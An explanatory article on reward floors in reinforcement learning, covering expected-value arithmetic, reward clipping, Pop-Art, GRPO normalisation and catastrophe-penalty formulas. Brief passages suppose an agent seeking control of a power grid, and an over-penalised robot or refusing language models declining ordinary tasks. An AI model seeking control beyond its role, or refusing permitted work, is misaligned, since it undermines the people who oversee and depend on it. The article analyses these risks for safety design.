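# Should a Superintelligence Be Able to Reason About Large Negative Rewards?

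## What a reward floor is, and the two arguments about it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, called an agent, learns from the consequences of its actions. Everything the agent acts on is called its environment. At each step the agent observes its environment, picks an action and receives a single number, the reward. The agent learns, or is built, to maximize its total reward over time.

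A reward floor is the lowest reward that such an agent can receive or treats as possible. Some designers set a floor on purpose, and some training methods impose one as a side effect. The floor's depth matters for safety because it limits how much a disaster can count against an action when the agent adds up rewards to compare its options. If the floor is a mild loss, the agent treats the worst catastrophe it can foresee as a mild loss. This matters most for a superintelligence, meaning a system that outperforms people at practically all intellectual work, because people may have no chance to correct its choices afterwards. Two arguments about how deep the floor should be reach opposite conclusions, both using simple arithmetic about rewards and probabilities.

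### How an agent adds up its rewards

Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), starts from the reward hypothesis, the idea that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected total of a number the agent receives. Their chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* includes the example of a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. The robot receives +1 for each can, −3 if its battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it, and 0 for most other steps. Its reward floor is −3, so the worst thing that can happen to it in a single step cancels out the reward for three cans. The reward would still be −3 if the stranded robot blocked a fire exit.

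The agent's return is the sum of its rewards from some moment onward, and its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. Many tasks have no natural end, and an endless sum of rewards can be infinite, so Sutton and Barto usually discount later rewards by multiplying each one by γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 on the next step counts as 1, the one after it as 0.99, and the one after that as about 0.98. A reward of 1 at every step forever then sums to 1/(1 − γ), which is 100.

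An agent seldom knows for certain what an action will lead to, so it compares expected returns, multiplying each possible return by its probability and adding the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes the same rule more generally. The orthodox theory recommends the option with the highest expected utility, where utility measures how desirable an outcome is to whoever is choosing. For a reinforcement-learning agent, the return serves as the utility.

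### Only relative size matters

How severe a reward of −1,000 is depends on what the agent ordinarily earns. The encyclopedia entry uses holidays as an example. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must have 3/4. If Amsterdam has 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok must have 4. Both scales describe the same preferences and lead to the same choices, so only the relative distances between the options' utilities carry information, not their absolute values.

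Rewards behave in the same way. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) includes a short proof that multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, or adding a constant to all of them, leaves the best policy unchanged. If every reward grows tenfold, every expected return grows tenfold, so the policy with the highest expected return stays the same.

Adding a constant to every reward is harmless only where the agent's lifetime is fixed. In a task that never ends, an extra amount c at every step raises the value of every situation by c/(1 − γ), so no comparison changes. In a task that can end, the agent may be able to influence how many times it collects the extra amount. Sutton and Barto leave this case as an exercise, but one of their examples settles it. A robot in a maze receives −1 for every step until it escapes, so it does best to escape quickly. If 2 is added to each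 of those rewards, the robot earns +1 for every step inside the maze and still nothing after it escapes, so the best policy is to stay in the maze forever.

"Large negative", then, means large compared with ordinary gains, so an agent can have a very low floor even if none of the rewards on its scale are negative. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, describe an agent that considers any reward from 0 to 1 possible but in practice receives only rewards between 1 − δ and 1, where δ (delta) is a small number. They point out that this has the same effect as giving the agent rewards between 0 and 1 and letting it believe in a floor of 1 − 1/δ. If δ is 0.01, that floor is −99, and both agents have the same amount to lose relative to their ordinary gains.

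### A shortcut and a safeguard

An agent that currently expects a reward of 0 can take a shortcut. The shortcut gives it a reward of 1 with probability 0.999, but with probability 0.001 it causes a disaster with a reward of −D instead. The expected value of the shortcut is 0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × D, and the agent refuses only if this is below zero, which requires D to be more than 999. More generally, an agent that could gain g at a risk p of disaster refuses when D exceeds g(1 − p)/p.

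Now suppose that some other danger already exists, and the agent can give up 1 unit of reward for a safeguard that lowers the chance of disaster by 0.001. The expected benefit is 0.001 × D, so the safeguard is worthwhile only if D is more than 1,000. The threshold for the shortcut was 999 because the agent collects the shortcut's gain only if nothing goes wrong, whereas it gives up the reward for the safeguard whether or not the disaster would have come. In general, the agent gives up c units of reward to lower the chance of disaster by q when D exceeds c/q.

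Suppose the people who run the agent would put the true harm of the disaster at a million or more. The agent's figure for D cannot go beyond its floor, and the agent bases its choices on that figure.

| Choice | Floor of −100 | Floor of −10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Take the shortcut | 0.999 − 0.1 = +0.899, so the agent takes it | 0.999 − 10 = −9.001, so the agent refuses |
| Buy the safeguard | 0.1 − 1 = −0.9, so the agent declines | 10 − 1 = +9, so the agent buys it |

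One shortcut at these odds will probably do no harm, but the agent with a floor of −100 has the same reason to take each later one. Over 1,000 such shortcuts, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%.

Both agents in the table assign the disaster the same probability, 0.001, and both may be able to describe the damage in full detail. They differ only in how much weight they give the damage. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the encyclopedia's entry on rivals to expected utility, separates a probability function, for how likely things are, from a utility function, for how good or bad the consequences are. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* applies the distinction to risk analysis, noting that a 0.001 chance of losing one dollar is better than a 0.001 chance of losing a million. An agent whose scale ends at a loss of one dollar would rate those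 two gambles as equally bad, however intelligent it was.

Two labels, coined here for convenience, mark the difference. A danger-aware agent has a reward scale that reaches low enough to weigh a catastrophe as far worse than an ordinary failure. A danger-oblivious agent has a scale that cannot express this, even if the agent predicts the catastrophe correctly. (Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2018), in *Danger-aware Adaptive Composition of DRL Agents for Self-navigation*, use "danger-aware" for something else, a robot controller that shifts between seeking its goal and avoiding obstacles according to an estimate of the current risk.)

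The agent's obliviousness is clearest when both kinds of trouble receive the lowest possible reward. Suppose the floor is −100, and the agent receives −100 both for a broken machine and for a fire that destroys the whole factory. If it must choose between certainly breaking the machine and a 99% risk of the fire, it compares expected rewards of −100 and −99 and chooses the risk of fire.

The labels "oblivious" and "danger-aware" are matters of degree. An agent with a floor of −L, facing a possible gain of 1, accepts any risk of disaster smaller than 1/(L + 1). That threshold is about one in a hundred for a floor of −100 and one in ten thousand for a floor of −10,000. The oblivious agent in the table will therefore still turn down a shortcut that it expects to end in disaster one time in ten. The danger-aware agent will take a shortcut with a one-in-a-million risk, however terrible the outcome,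 because refusing it would require a floor below −999,999.

### Floors on rewards and floors on returns

So far the disaster has been a single bad reward, but in practice its effects may last, and the return can then fall far below the floor on each reward. Suppose an agent's rewards never fall below −1, and a catastrophe means −1 at every step from then on. If γ is 0.99, the return is −100. If γ is 0.999, it is −1,000, which is just enough for the agent to refuse the shortcut. How much an agent will give up to avoid a lasting disaster therefore depends on L/(1 − γ), not on L alone.

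But discounting also shrinks disasters that are far in the future. With γ at 0.99, a reward of −10,000 that is 1,000 steps away counts for about −0.4 today. The danger-aware agent from the table would accept the certainty of that disaster for a gain of 1 now. A deep floor therefore gives little protection against slow catastrophes unless the agent also gives enough weight to the distant future.

The other complication is that an agent can have a lot to lose even if it never receives a negative reward. Suppose that rewards run from 0 to 1 and the agent earns close to 1 at each step. With γ at 0.99, its return is close to 100. Sutton and Barto treat the end of an episode as a state that gives zero reward forever, so if something stops the agent's rewards for good, its return falls to 0. The agent therefore has up to 100 to lose, as much as an agent that expects no other rewards and faces a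 one-off penalty of −100. It will avoid disasters that end its own rewards, such as the destruction of the hardware it runs on, but it has no reason to avoid a disaster that leaves them untouched, such as a flood that drowns a distant city. So the disasters it avoids depend partly on how its ordinary rewards compare with the zero it receives after shutdown. Designers choose this separately from the depth of the floor.

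### The argument for depth

The argument against a shallow floor follows from the table. Some outcomes are enormously worse than an ordinary failure, and an agent that maximises expected reward can take this into account only through the size of its rewards. If the floor is too shallow, the agent will take small risks of catastrophe for trivial gains and will not make trivial sacrifices to reduce the chance of one. People who put such an agent in charge of anything important will see it behave in ways they would not accept from a human employee, even though it is correctly maximising its expected reward.

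The problem is easy to miss in a laboratory. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) notes that an Atari game limits how bad a wrong move can be, since the agent loses some points or takes some damage, while mistakes in the real world can do much more harm. A range of rewards that suits the game may be far too narrow for an agent that runs a power grid.

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) applied a version of this reasoning in *Trial without Error*. In two Atari games, they set the penalty for a catastrophe well above the largest return the agent could earn, so that causing one would be "never rational" as a route to later reward. In a third game, no such penalty was possible because their training method reduced every reward to +1 or −1. A penalty larger than the maximum return deters an agent from causing a catastrophe deliberately, but deterring it from taking small risks requires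 a larger penalty. If the most an agent can earn is 100, a penalty of 101 stops it from trading a certain catastrophe for that whole sum, but not from taking the shortcut with its 0.001 risk.

The argument is sound for an agent that maximises expected reward and has nothing else to restrain it. Both conditions can fail. A designer can forbid certain actions or, as Saunders and colleagues mainly propose, give a human the power to block them. A deeper floor also magnifies errors of prediction. If an agent misjudges the probability of a disaster by 0.001, its estimate of an action's value is off by 0.1 with a floor of −100, and by 10, or ten ordinary gains, with a floor of −10,000. An agent that predicts badly and weighs disasters heavily may go to great lengths to avoid dangers that do not exist.

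### The argument about roles

The opposing argument starts from that weakness. On this view, less able agents should not hold positions where a mistake could do great harm, and a shallow floor helps keep them out. There are two very different ways to understand how the floor would do this.

One argument is that a shallow floor helps people keep an agent out of high-stakes work. Anyone who knows the agent's reward scale can see in advance that it is unfit for such work, and tests will also show this because the agent keeps taking gambles that no grid operator would tolerate. A weak agent with a deep floor is harder to screen out, because it may act cautiously enough in trials to win the position and then lack the skill for it. But a shallow floor protects only if people recognize it as a sign of unfitness and act on it, and a written restriction on the agent's use might protect just as well.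 If a company installs the agent anyway, the floor makes matters worse, because the agent does the job with the carelessness shown in the table.

The other version concerns the agent's own motives. Suppose an agent believes that taking control of a power grid would lower the chance of a disaster by 0.01. With a floor of −10,000, control is worth 100 to the agent, and it will give up a hundred ordinary gains to get it. With a floor of −100, control is worth only 1, and the agent will seldom bother. If the agent has overestimated itself and its control would raise the risk by 0.01, everyone is safer when it doesn't want control. This version is the more interesting of the two because it doesn't depend on anyone's vigilance. However, it covers only the wish to prevent harm. If running the grid also gave the agent a reward of 5 at every step, an agent with a floor of −100 would want control for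 that reward, and the floor would not reduce that incentive.

The argument for depth concerns how an agent behaves in a position, and the argument about roles concerns whether it gets that position, so both can be right. They conflict when nobody can check the agent's competence. If the agent is as able as it believes, a shallow floor removes its reason to help when help would matter most. The hardest case for the argument about roles is a catastrophe that humans cannot stop without the agent. If the agent is less able than it believes, a deep floor gives it a strong reason to interfere.

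## Training methods that erase the size of a loss

Many training methods clip or rescale rewards before the agent learns from them, because learning tends to fail when rewards are very large or very uneven. Some of these methods erase the difference between a large loss and a small one. For example, clipping can make an agent treat a penalty of −1,000 as −1.

### Clipped rewards in Atari games

In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) at DeepMind trained a neural network to play seven Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. The network predicted the return that would follow each available action, and the agent usually took the action with the highest prediction. The reward was the change in the game's score, but during training the researchers turned every positive reward into 1 and every negative reward into −1. DeepMind's better-known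 2015 version also kept all rewards between −1 and 1.

Mnih and colleagues clipped rewards because larger rewards can cause larger changes to the network during training. After each prediction, the training program compares the predicted return with what happened and changes the network's weights by an amount that grows with the error. A point in Pong is worth 1, while a single ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can be worth 1,600, so settings that produce sensible weight changes in Pong would produce changes that are far too large in Ms. Pac-Man. With clipped rewards, the same settings worked for all seven games, and the system beat earlier methods on six of them and a human expert on three. Mnih and colleagues acknowledged that clipping could hurt performance, since the agent cannot tell a large reward from a small one.

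An agent trained on clipped rewards maximises how often it scores rather than how much. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) notes that this heuristic tends to give good results on Atari because it happens to suit the design of many of the games. It would work very badly for the shortcut from the previous section, which carries a 0.001 risk of disaster. If the designer sets the disaster at −10,000 and the training program clips it to −1, the shortcut's expected value is 0.999 − 0.001 = +0.998. When losses are clipped at −1, the agent will accept any risk of disaster below one half for a gain of 1.

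### Rescaling without losing the size

van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, showed that stable training doesn't require clipping. Their method, Pop-Art, keeps a running average μ and a running spread σ of the returns that the network is learning to predict. The network learns the rescaled figure (return − μ)/σ, which stays in a manageable range, and the agent recovers the real prediction by multiplying by σ and adding μ.

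μ and σ keep changing, and each change would shift every prediction the network has already learned. Pop-Art prevents this by adjusting the network's last layer at the same time, so that all predictions in the original units stay exactly the same. Suppose μ is 0 and σ is 10, and the network represents an expected loss of −50 as −5. If a huge loss elsewhere raises σ to 100, the network then represents −50 as −0.5.

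One of their experiments resembles the problem of rare disasters. A network had to convert binary numbers into ordinary ones. The answers lay between 0 and 1,023, except that every thousandth example had the answer 65,535. Without rescaling, the network needed very small learning steps to keep the rare large answer from disrupting its training, and it hardly improved between those examples. With Pop-Art it learned much faster and handled both the usual answers and the large one. However, the task involved only prediction, not decisions, and the large answer came at regular intervals, unlike real disasters.

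They then trained agents on 57 Atari games with clipping, with neither clipping nor Pop-Art, and with Pop-Art instead of clipping. With neither, the typical size of the learning updates differed between games by a factor of more than a million, so no single setting could suit them all. With Pop-Art, 95% of games fell between roughly 1 and 20. The scores changed a great deal, in both directions:

| Game | Score with clipping | Score with Pop-Art |
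|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,711 | 4,964 |
| Centipede | 5,409 | 49,066 |
| Gopher | 14,841 | 56,218 |
| Time Pilot | 8,339 | 4,870 |
| Video Pinball | 309,942 | 56,287 |
| Star Gunner | 60,142 | 589 |

In Ms. Pac-Man, the clipped agent did not favor ghosts over pellets, while the Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts. In Time Pilot, the Pop-Art agent went straight for a valuable mothership and advanced to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership, shot at anything that moved and scored more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute the Pop-Art agent's lower score partly to the discount factor of 0.99, which limited both agents to rewards within about a dozen seconds. Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping on 32 of the 57 games, and the median difference was close to zero.

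Clipping changed what the agents did, and removing it did not worsen their performance on average. However, the behaviours the paper describes all involve large gains. The arithmetic implies that an unclipped agent would also take more care over large losses, but the games did not test this.

Later work showed more clearly how removing clipping can hurt learning. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) trained one agent on all 57 games at once. Its median score was 110% of human performance with clipped rewards and 101% with unclipped ones. Without Pop-Art, the same kind of agent reached barely 60% with clipped rewards and close to 0% with unclipped ones. Multiplying all rewards by a constant leaves the best policy unchanged in theory, but it can stop a learner from finding that policy. In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026), an ordinary learner scored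 0.993 on a simple catching game, but only 0.002 after the researchers multiplied every reward by 1,000. With Pop-Art, it scored 0.996 at the larger scale.

### Group normalisation in language models

Developers also use reinforcement learning to improve language models, the programs that generate text in systems such as ChatGPT. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a popular method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer receives a reward, commonly 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. To calculate an answer's advantage, the training program subtracts the group's average reward from the answer's reward and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards are spread. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely,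 in proportion to the size of the advantage.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a task. Seven succeed and receive a reward of 1, and one fails. The failure receives −1 if it is ordinary and −1,000 if it is a disaster.

| | Failure scored −1 | Failure scored −1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.75 | −124.125 |
| Standard deviation | 0.66 | 331.05 |
| Advantage of each success | +0.38 | +0.38 |
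| Advantage of the failure | −2.65 | −2.65 |

The disaster produces the same advantages as the ordinary failure. An attempt's advantage is its distance from the group's average divided by the standard deviation. Making the failure worse increases both by the same factor, so its advantage stays at −√7 however bad it is. In any group of n attempts, the lowest possible advantage is −√(n − 1). *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in groups of two, the advantages keep only the sign of the difference between the rewards, which is much the same information as Mnih and colleagues' agents received in 2013.

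GRPO and Pop-Art both divide by a spread. GRPO discards the spread after each group, while Pop-Art stores it and multiplies it back in when the agent compares actions.

The method still gives a disaster a lower advantage than an ordinary failure in the same group, but the ordinary failure then looks good by comparison. With six successes at 1, one failure at −1 and one disaster at −1,000, the failure's advantage is +0.37, almost the same as a success, so training makes it more likely.

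The shortcut shows what this does to a choice. Suppose that in each group of eight, four attempts take the shortcut and four refuse it for a reward of 0. Out of 1,000 groups, about 996 will contain no disaster and about four will contain one. Adding up the advantages of all the attempts that took the shortcut gives a rough idea of which way training pushes the model:

| | Disaster scored −100 | Disaster scored −10,000 |
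|---|---|---|
| With the division | about +3,980 | about +3,980 |
| Without the division | about +1,800 | about −18,000 |

Without the division, training encourages the shortcut when the disaster scores −100 and discourages it when the disaster scores −10,000, consistent with the expected rewards. With the division, training encourages the shortcut in both cases, because the four disasters together subtract about 6 from the total regardless of their score. This calculation is simplified. Real training also limits each update in other ways, and the mix of attempts changes as the model learns, but neither restores the lost information about the size of the loss.

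This weakens one version of the argument about roles, which relied on people being able to tell from an agent's reward scale that the agent was unfit for dangerous work. Someone who reads −10,000 in the reward function would conclude that the agent is danger-aware, even though training has given it a scale that ends at −2.65.

*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) describes a smaller-scale case of the same failure. It found that GRPO's division pushes models towards overconfidence when they learn to predict the probability of uncertain events. One of the rewards it analyses is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened, which penalises confident mistakes severely. Suppose an event has a true chance of 90%, and the model predicts either 90% or 99%. If the event happens, the 99% prediction earns about 0.1 more than the 90% prediction, and if it doesn't, the 99% prediction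 earns 2.3 less. The 90% prediction therefore earns more on average. But in a group containing just these two answers, the division makes both differences the same size, so training favours the 99% prediction, which scores higher nine times out of ten. When the researchers removed the division, the models' predictions were well calibrated. This seems to be the closest thing to direct evidence that group normalisation makes a model neglect rare, large losses, though the losses here are wrong forecasts and not disasters.

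### Dropping the division

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, proposed a variant called Dr. GRPO that subtracts the average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In the example of eight attempts, the ordinary failure then has an advantage of −1.75, and the disaster has an advantage of −875.875, about 500 times as large in magnitude.

Liu and colleagues removed this division because it gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard, where nearly all the answers receive the same reward and the standard deviation is small. They also removed an adjustment for answer length. In their tests on mathematics problems, the new method kept the model's accuracy and made its wrong answers much shorter. But every answer in those tests received 1 or 0, so we can't tell from the results how the method would cope with a reward of −1,000.

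Dr. GRPO might cope badly with such a disaster. Clipping and Pop-Art were meant to deal with numbers like an advantage of −876, and the seven successes in that group would each get an advantage of +125 merely for not being the disaster. Dr. GRPO also limits how far repeated updates from the same batch can change the probability of an answer, and the limit is the same however bad the disaster is. A compromise is to divide by the spread across a whole batch of questions, which Liu and colleagues describe as the more usual practice in reinforcement learning. A disaster would then still count for far more than an ordinary failure in the same batch, but the advantages in that batch would still be scaled down relative to those in other batches.

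Practice in 2026 is mixed. *When Rewards Depend on the Group* still describes the division as standard GRPO, although its experiments leave it out. *AgentMath* (2025), a recipe for models that solve mathematics problems with software tools, keeps the division. So does *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), which uses DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) defends the division, arguing that it automatically adjusts the size of the learning steps to each question.

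The case against the division is mostly that it magnifies small differences in reward. *TreeRPO* (2025) observes that rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 1 produce the same advantages as rewards of 0.49, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.51. If the gap between 0.49 and 0.51 is only noise, the model learns from noise, and *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the problem grows as the spread of rewards shrinks. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division improved results when a second model graded the answers on a fine scale, but predicted little effect where rewards are sparse and free of noise. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) omits the division by default because its rewards measure degrees of quality. None of these papers aims to make a model weigh disasters properly, but a danger-aware agent would also need the change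 they recommend.

For most current language models, though, the rewards never included a large loss for the division to erase. The worst possible answer might receive 0 and the best 1. The division becomes important once somebody tries to add a large loss, for example by setting a penalty for catastrophes.

### Penalties described in a prompt

A simpler test might be to ask a language model to choose between options with large and small penalties, and see whether the size makes a difference. In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) did something close to this with nine models from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

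The researchers told each model to pick 1, 2 or 3, which would earn it that many points, and to get as many points as possible. They added that picking 3 would bring a momentary feeling of pain. They rated the pain from 1 to 10 in some prompts and described it in words in others, from "extremely mild" to "excruciating". They ran every version 50 times. In a control version without pain or pleasure, all nine models picked 3 every time. A second experiment attached pleasure to option 2 instead.

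A model that weighs the penalty should pick 3 when the pain is slight and switch to 2 when it is severe. The researchers fitted a curve to each model's choices and defined the threshold as the level at which the probability of picking 3 fell below one half. On the numerical pain scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ switched this way. Each extra point of pain multiplied the odds of picking 3 by 0.06 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.2 for GPT-4o and 0.23 for Command R+. GPT-4o mini made a comparable switch only for pleasure, so four of the nine models made at least one such trade-off.

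The size of the penalty had little effect on other models. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided pain at every level, even 1 out of 10. With the verbal descriptions, LLaMA 3.1-405b chose points however severe the pain. Some results were odd. Command R+ switched away from 3 as the descriptions got worse, then went back to it for "excruciating" pain. Claude 3 Opus refused to play in more than three-quarters of the runs with "extremely intense" pain, but in fewer than a tenth of those with "excruciating" pain. Keeling and colleagues suspect that the models did not rank the descriptions by severity as intended.

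These results don't measure the reward scale used in training, because the experiment gave the model no reward and didn't change its weights. A score of 3 points and a pain rating of 10 were both just text in the prompt. Models learn from human writing, in which people accept mild discomfort for a benefit and avoid agony, and a model can reproduce that pattern whatever rewards it later receives. Keeling and colleagues raise the possibility that the models represent how pain motivates people without being motivated by it. They also suggest that the models that avoided even slight pain did so because their developers had trained them to be harmless.

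A language model that has only received rewards of 0 and 1 can read about a gamble with a possible penalty of −1,000, multiply the penalty by its probability and turn the gamble down. So a model that never received a large penalty in training won't necessarily be careless about a danger it can describe. The Atari agents were different because their choices came entirely from predicted rewards. But a language model trained with a penalty of −1,000 might still ignore a written warning if the warning looks nothing like the situations in which it received the penalty.

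A proper test would train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with a penalty of −1 for the worst outcome and the other with −1,000, and then compare how much risk each copy takes. If every attempt receives either 1 or the penalty, GRPO's division cancels the difference in penalty size, so both copies would receive practically identical updates and should take the same risks.

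## Penalties for catastrophes in reinforcement learning

The most direct way to make an agent aware of danger is to give it a large negative reward for every disaster and leave that reward unclipped during training. If the penalty is too small, the agent accepts the disaster in order to finish its task. If it is too large, the agent may learn slowly or refuse to act. Researchers have worked out how large the penalty must be in simple settings. But even a penalty of the right size may not work for long, because an agent that learns with a neural network can forget a disaster it has stopped causing, and then cause it again.

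### A short route and a long one

Suppose a delivery robot receives −1 for every step until it arrives. The short route takes 5 steps but ends beside an open stairwell, where the robot has a 0.1 chance of falling. The long route takes 15 steps and ends with a 0.001 chance of a fall. The robot can also stay where it is until the episode ends after 50 steps. A fall ends the episode and adds a reward of −P, where P is the penalty. Without discounting, the expected returns are:

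| Penalty P | Short route (−5 − 0.1P) | Long route (−15 − 0.001P) | Stay put | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −6 | −15.01 | −50 | Short route |
| 1,000 | −105 | −16 | −50 | Long route |
| 100,000 | −10,005 | −115 | −50 | Stay put |

The robot prefers the long route once P exceeds about 101. The long route is a kind of safeguard, so the earlier rule applies. The route adds 10 steps and lowers the risk by 0.099, and 10/0.099 is about 101. If the short route's risk were only 0.002, the long route would lower the risk by just 0.001, and P would have to exceed 10,000.

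When P exceeds 35,000, the robot stops delivering altogether. That is the right choice if a fall would do that much harm. If the designer inflated the penalty as a precaution, the robot has become useless for no good reason. No penalty could make the robot stop delivering if the long route carried no risk.

### Tasks with a perfectly safe policy

Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, proved that a finite penalty is always enough in a world without chance, provided that failures come promptly. They divide situations into safe ones, where the agent can still avoid failure forever, and doomed ones, where failure will follow whatever the agent does. A robot that has just driven off a shelf is doomed, although it hasn't hit the floor yet. The proof assumes that no more than T steps can pass between the agent entering a doomed situation and failing. An agent that starts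 in a safe situation will then never choose to leave safety if the penalty exceeds

P* = [G + (a − b)/γ − V] / γ^T

The symbols mean:

- γ is the discount factor.
- G is the most an agent could collect in doomed situations before it fails. If R is the highest reward available there, G is R(1 − γ^(T+1))/(1 − γ).
- a is the highest reward for any action that leads to a doomed situation, and b is the lowest reward for any action that keeps the agent safe.
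- V is the return of the best safe policy from the worst safe starting point.

The part in square brackets measures how much more attractive failure could be than safety, taking the worst case for every term. Dividing by γ^T makes up for discounting, which shrinks a delayed penalty. With γ at 0.99, a delay of 10 steps raises the required penalty by about 11%, and a delay of 1,000 steps multiplies it by about 23,000.

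Massiani and colleagues illustrate this with a robot on a shelf. Its reward is -1 per unit of time until it reaches the far end, and +1 per unit of time while it is falling. If discounting shrinks rewards by a factor of about 2.7 per unit of time, their formula gives a minimum penalty of about 4.4 for a fall that lasts one unit, 295 for five units and 43,900 for ten. They recommend penalising the earliest event that makes failure certain, which here is leaving the shelf rather than hitting the floor.

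The required penalty also depends on how the designer rewards the task. In a simulation, a satellite had to avoid crashing or drifting out of radio range. When it received a reward of 1 at its target and 0 everywhere else, any penalty above zero was enough. When it received 1 for being near the right height at any speed, the penalty had to be 111, because the satellite could collect rewards while already on course to fail. When it lost points for moving fast and for using its thruster, the penalty had to be 136, because some safe positions offered lower task rewards than positions where failure was unavoidable.

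Some designs need no negative reward. *RECREG* (2026), a method for blocking unsafe actions during training, gives every unsafe action a value of 0. If the ordinary rewards are never negative, every safe action is worth at least 0, so breaking ties in favour of safe actions is enough to rank them above unsafe ones.

A penalty can't set a tolerable level of risk. Massiani and colleagues describe an agent that can take an action which pays 1 but leads to failure, and a designer who would accept failure one time in ten. In their example, the agent always takes the action if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10 the agent is indifferent, so it may fail at any rate from never to always.

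### Tasks where every policy carries some risk

Massiani and colleagues left chance out of their analysis, but few real tasks offer a policy with no risk at all. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, looked for a penalty that makes the agent choose the policy with the lowest probability of disaster. They consider tasks without discounting that always end, either in a safe state or in an unsafe one. Their result is that the agent picks a safest policy if the reward for every unsafe ending is below

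(R_MIN − R_MAX) × diameter / controllability

R_MIN and R_MAX are the lowest and highest ordinary rewards. If this figure is higher than R_MIN, R_MIN is used instead. The diameter is the largest expected number of steps the task can take, over all starting points and all policies that are certain to finish. Controllability measures how much the agent's choices affect safety. Each pair of policies has a starting point where their chances of ending safely differ most, and controllability is the smallest of these differences over all pairs.

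In the delivery example without the option of staying put, R_MIN is −1, R_MAX is 0, the diameter is 15 and the controllability is 0.099. The formula gives a penalty of about 152, though any penalty above 101 would be enough. The formula's penalty is higher because it must work for any rewards between −1 and 0, including ones that favor the short route more.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues also claim that any smaller penalty leads to unsafe behaviour whatever the task's rewards are, but an agent needs no penalty if the safest route is also the shortest. Taken literally, their definition makes controllability zero whenever two different policies are equally safe, and the formula is then undefined. The formula is best read as a guide to what makes a large penalty necessary: long tasks, a wide range of rewards, and choices that change the risk only slightly.

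*The Oversight Game* (2025), which studies an agent that can ask a human to check its actions, derives a bound of the same form in a different way. The penalty for a violation must exceed c/((1 − γ)η), where c is the most reward the agent can lose in one step by asking and being overseen, and η (eta) is the smallest probability of a violation under any unsafe policy. With c at 1 and γ at 0.99, the penalty must exceed 1,000 if η is 0.1, and a million if η is 0.0001. If unsafe policies can have arbitrarily small risks of a violation, no finite penalty satisfies the bound. As with the shortcut, whether a floor is low enough depends on the smallest risk that the designer wants the agent to refuse.

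An agent can rarely calculate the diameter or the controllability of its environment, so Nangue Tasse and colleagues had it estimate the penalty as it learned. The agent tracks the highest and lowest returns it has predicted so far, and whenever it enters an unsafe state, it receives the lowest minus the highest as its reward. If accidents keep happening, it predicts lower returns and the penalty grows. They tested this on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles, where the usual reward for a collision was only −1. Agents trained with standard methods, including two designed to respect safety limits, took risky paths and collided often. The agent with the estimated penalty collided far less and still learned to reach the goal, though it received less reward.

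The method gives every disaster the same penalty, so the agent is careful about disasters in general but can't weigh a terrible one against a minor one. Nangue Tasse and colleagues point out that breaking a vase is less serious than hitting a baby, and suggest scaling the penalty to the severity of the disaster. In *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*, Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026) return to the difficulty of designing penalties by hand.

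### What an excessive penalty costs

The formulas describe the best policy for a given set of rewards, but the agent still has to find that policy by trial and error. Massiani and colleagues warn that a penalty far above the minimum, which in theory doesn't affect their agents, can in practice discourage exploration and make the calculations numerically unstable. The smallest sufficient penalty is therefore usually best.

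Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested penalties from 0 to 5 in a small grid world where the agent had to reach a goal without stepping into lava, and where a random move replaced its chosen one a quarter of the time. With small penalties, many episodes ended in the lava, and with large ones the agent took longer to learn. The penalty that the agent estimated for itself gave a good balance between avoiding the lava and learning quickly.

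A large penalty can also stop an agent from practising. Suppose the delivery robot still falls on 10% of its attempts at the long route. With a penalty of 1,000, the long route has an expected return of −15 − 100 = −115, so staying put at −50 looks better. Practice would have cut the risk to 0.1% and raised the expected return to −16, but the robot gets no practice if it stays put.

The same caution could be useful outside training. If the robot knows that it is clumsy and has a safe alternative, a very negative minimum reward keeps it away from the stairs. The worry about weak agents in dangerous roles therefore applies mainly to agents that overestimate their abilities.

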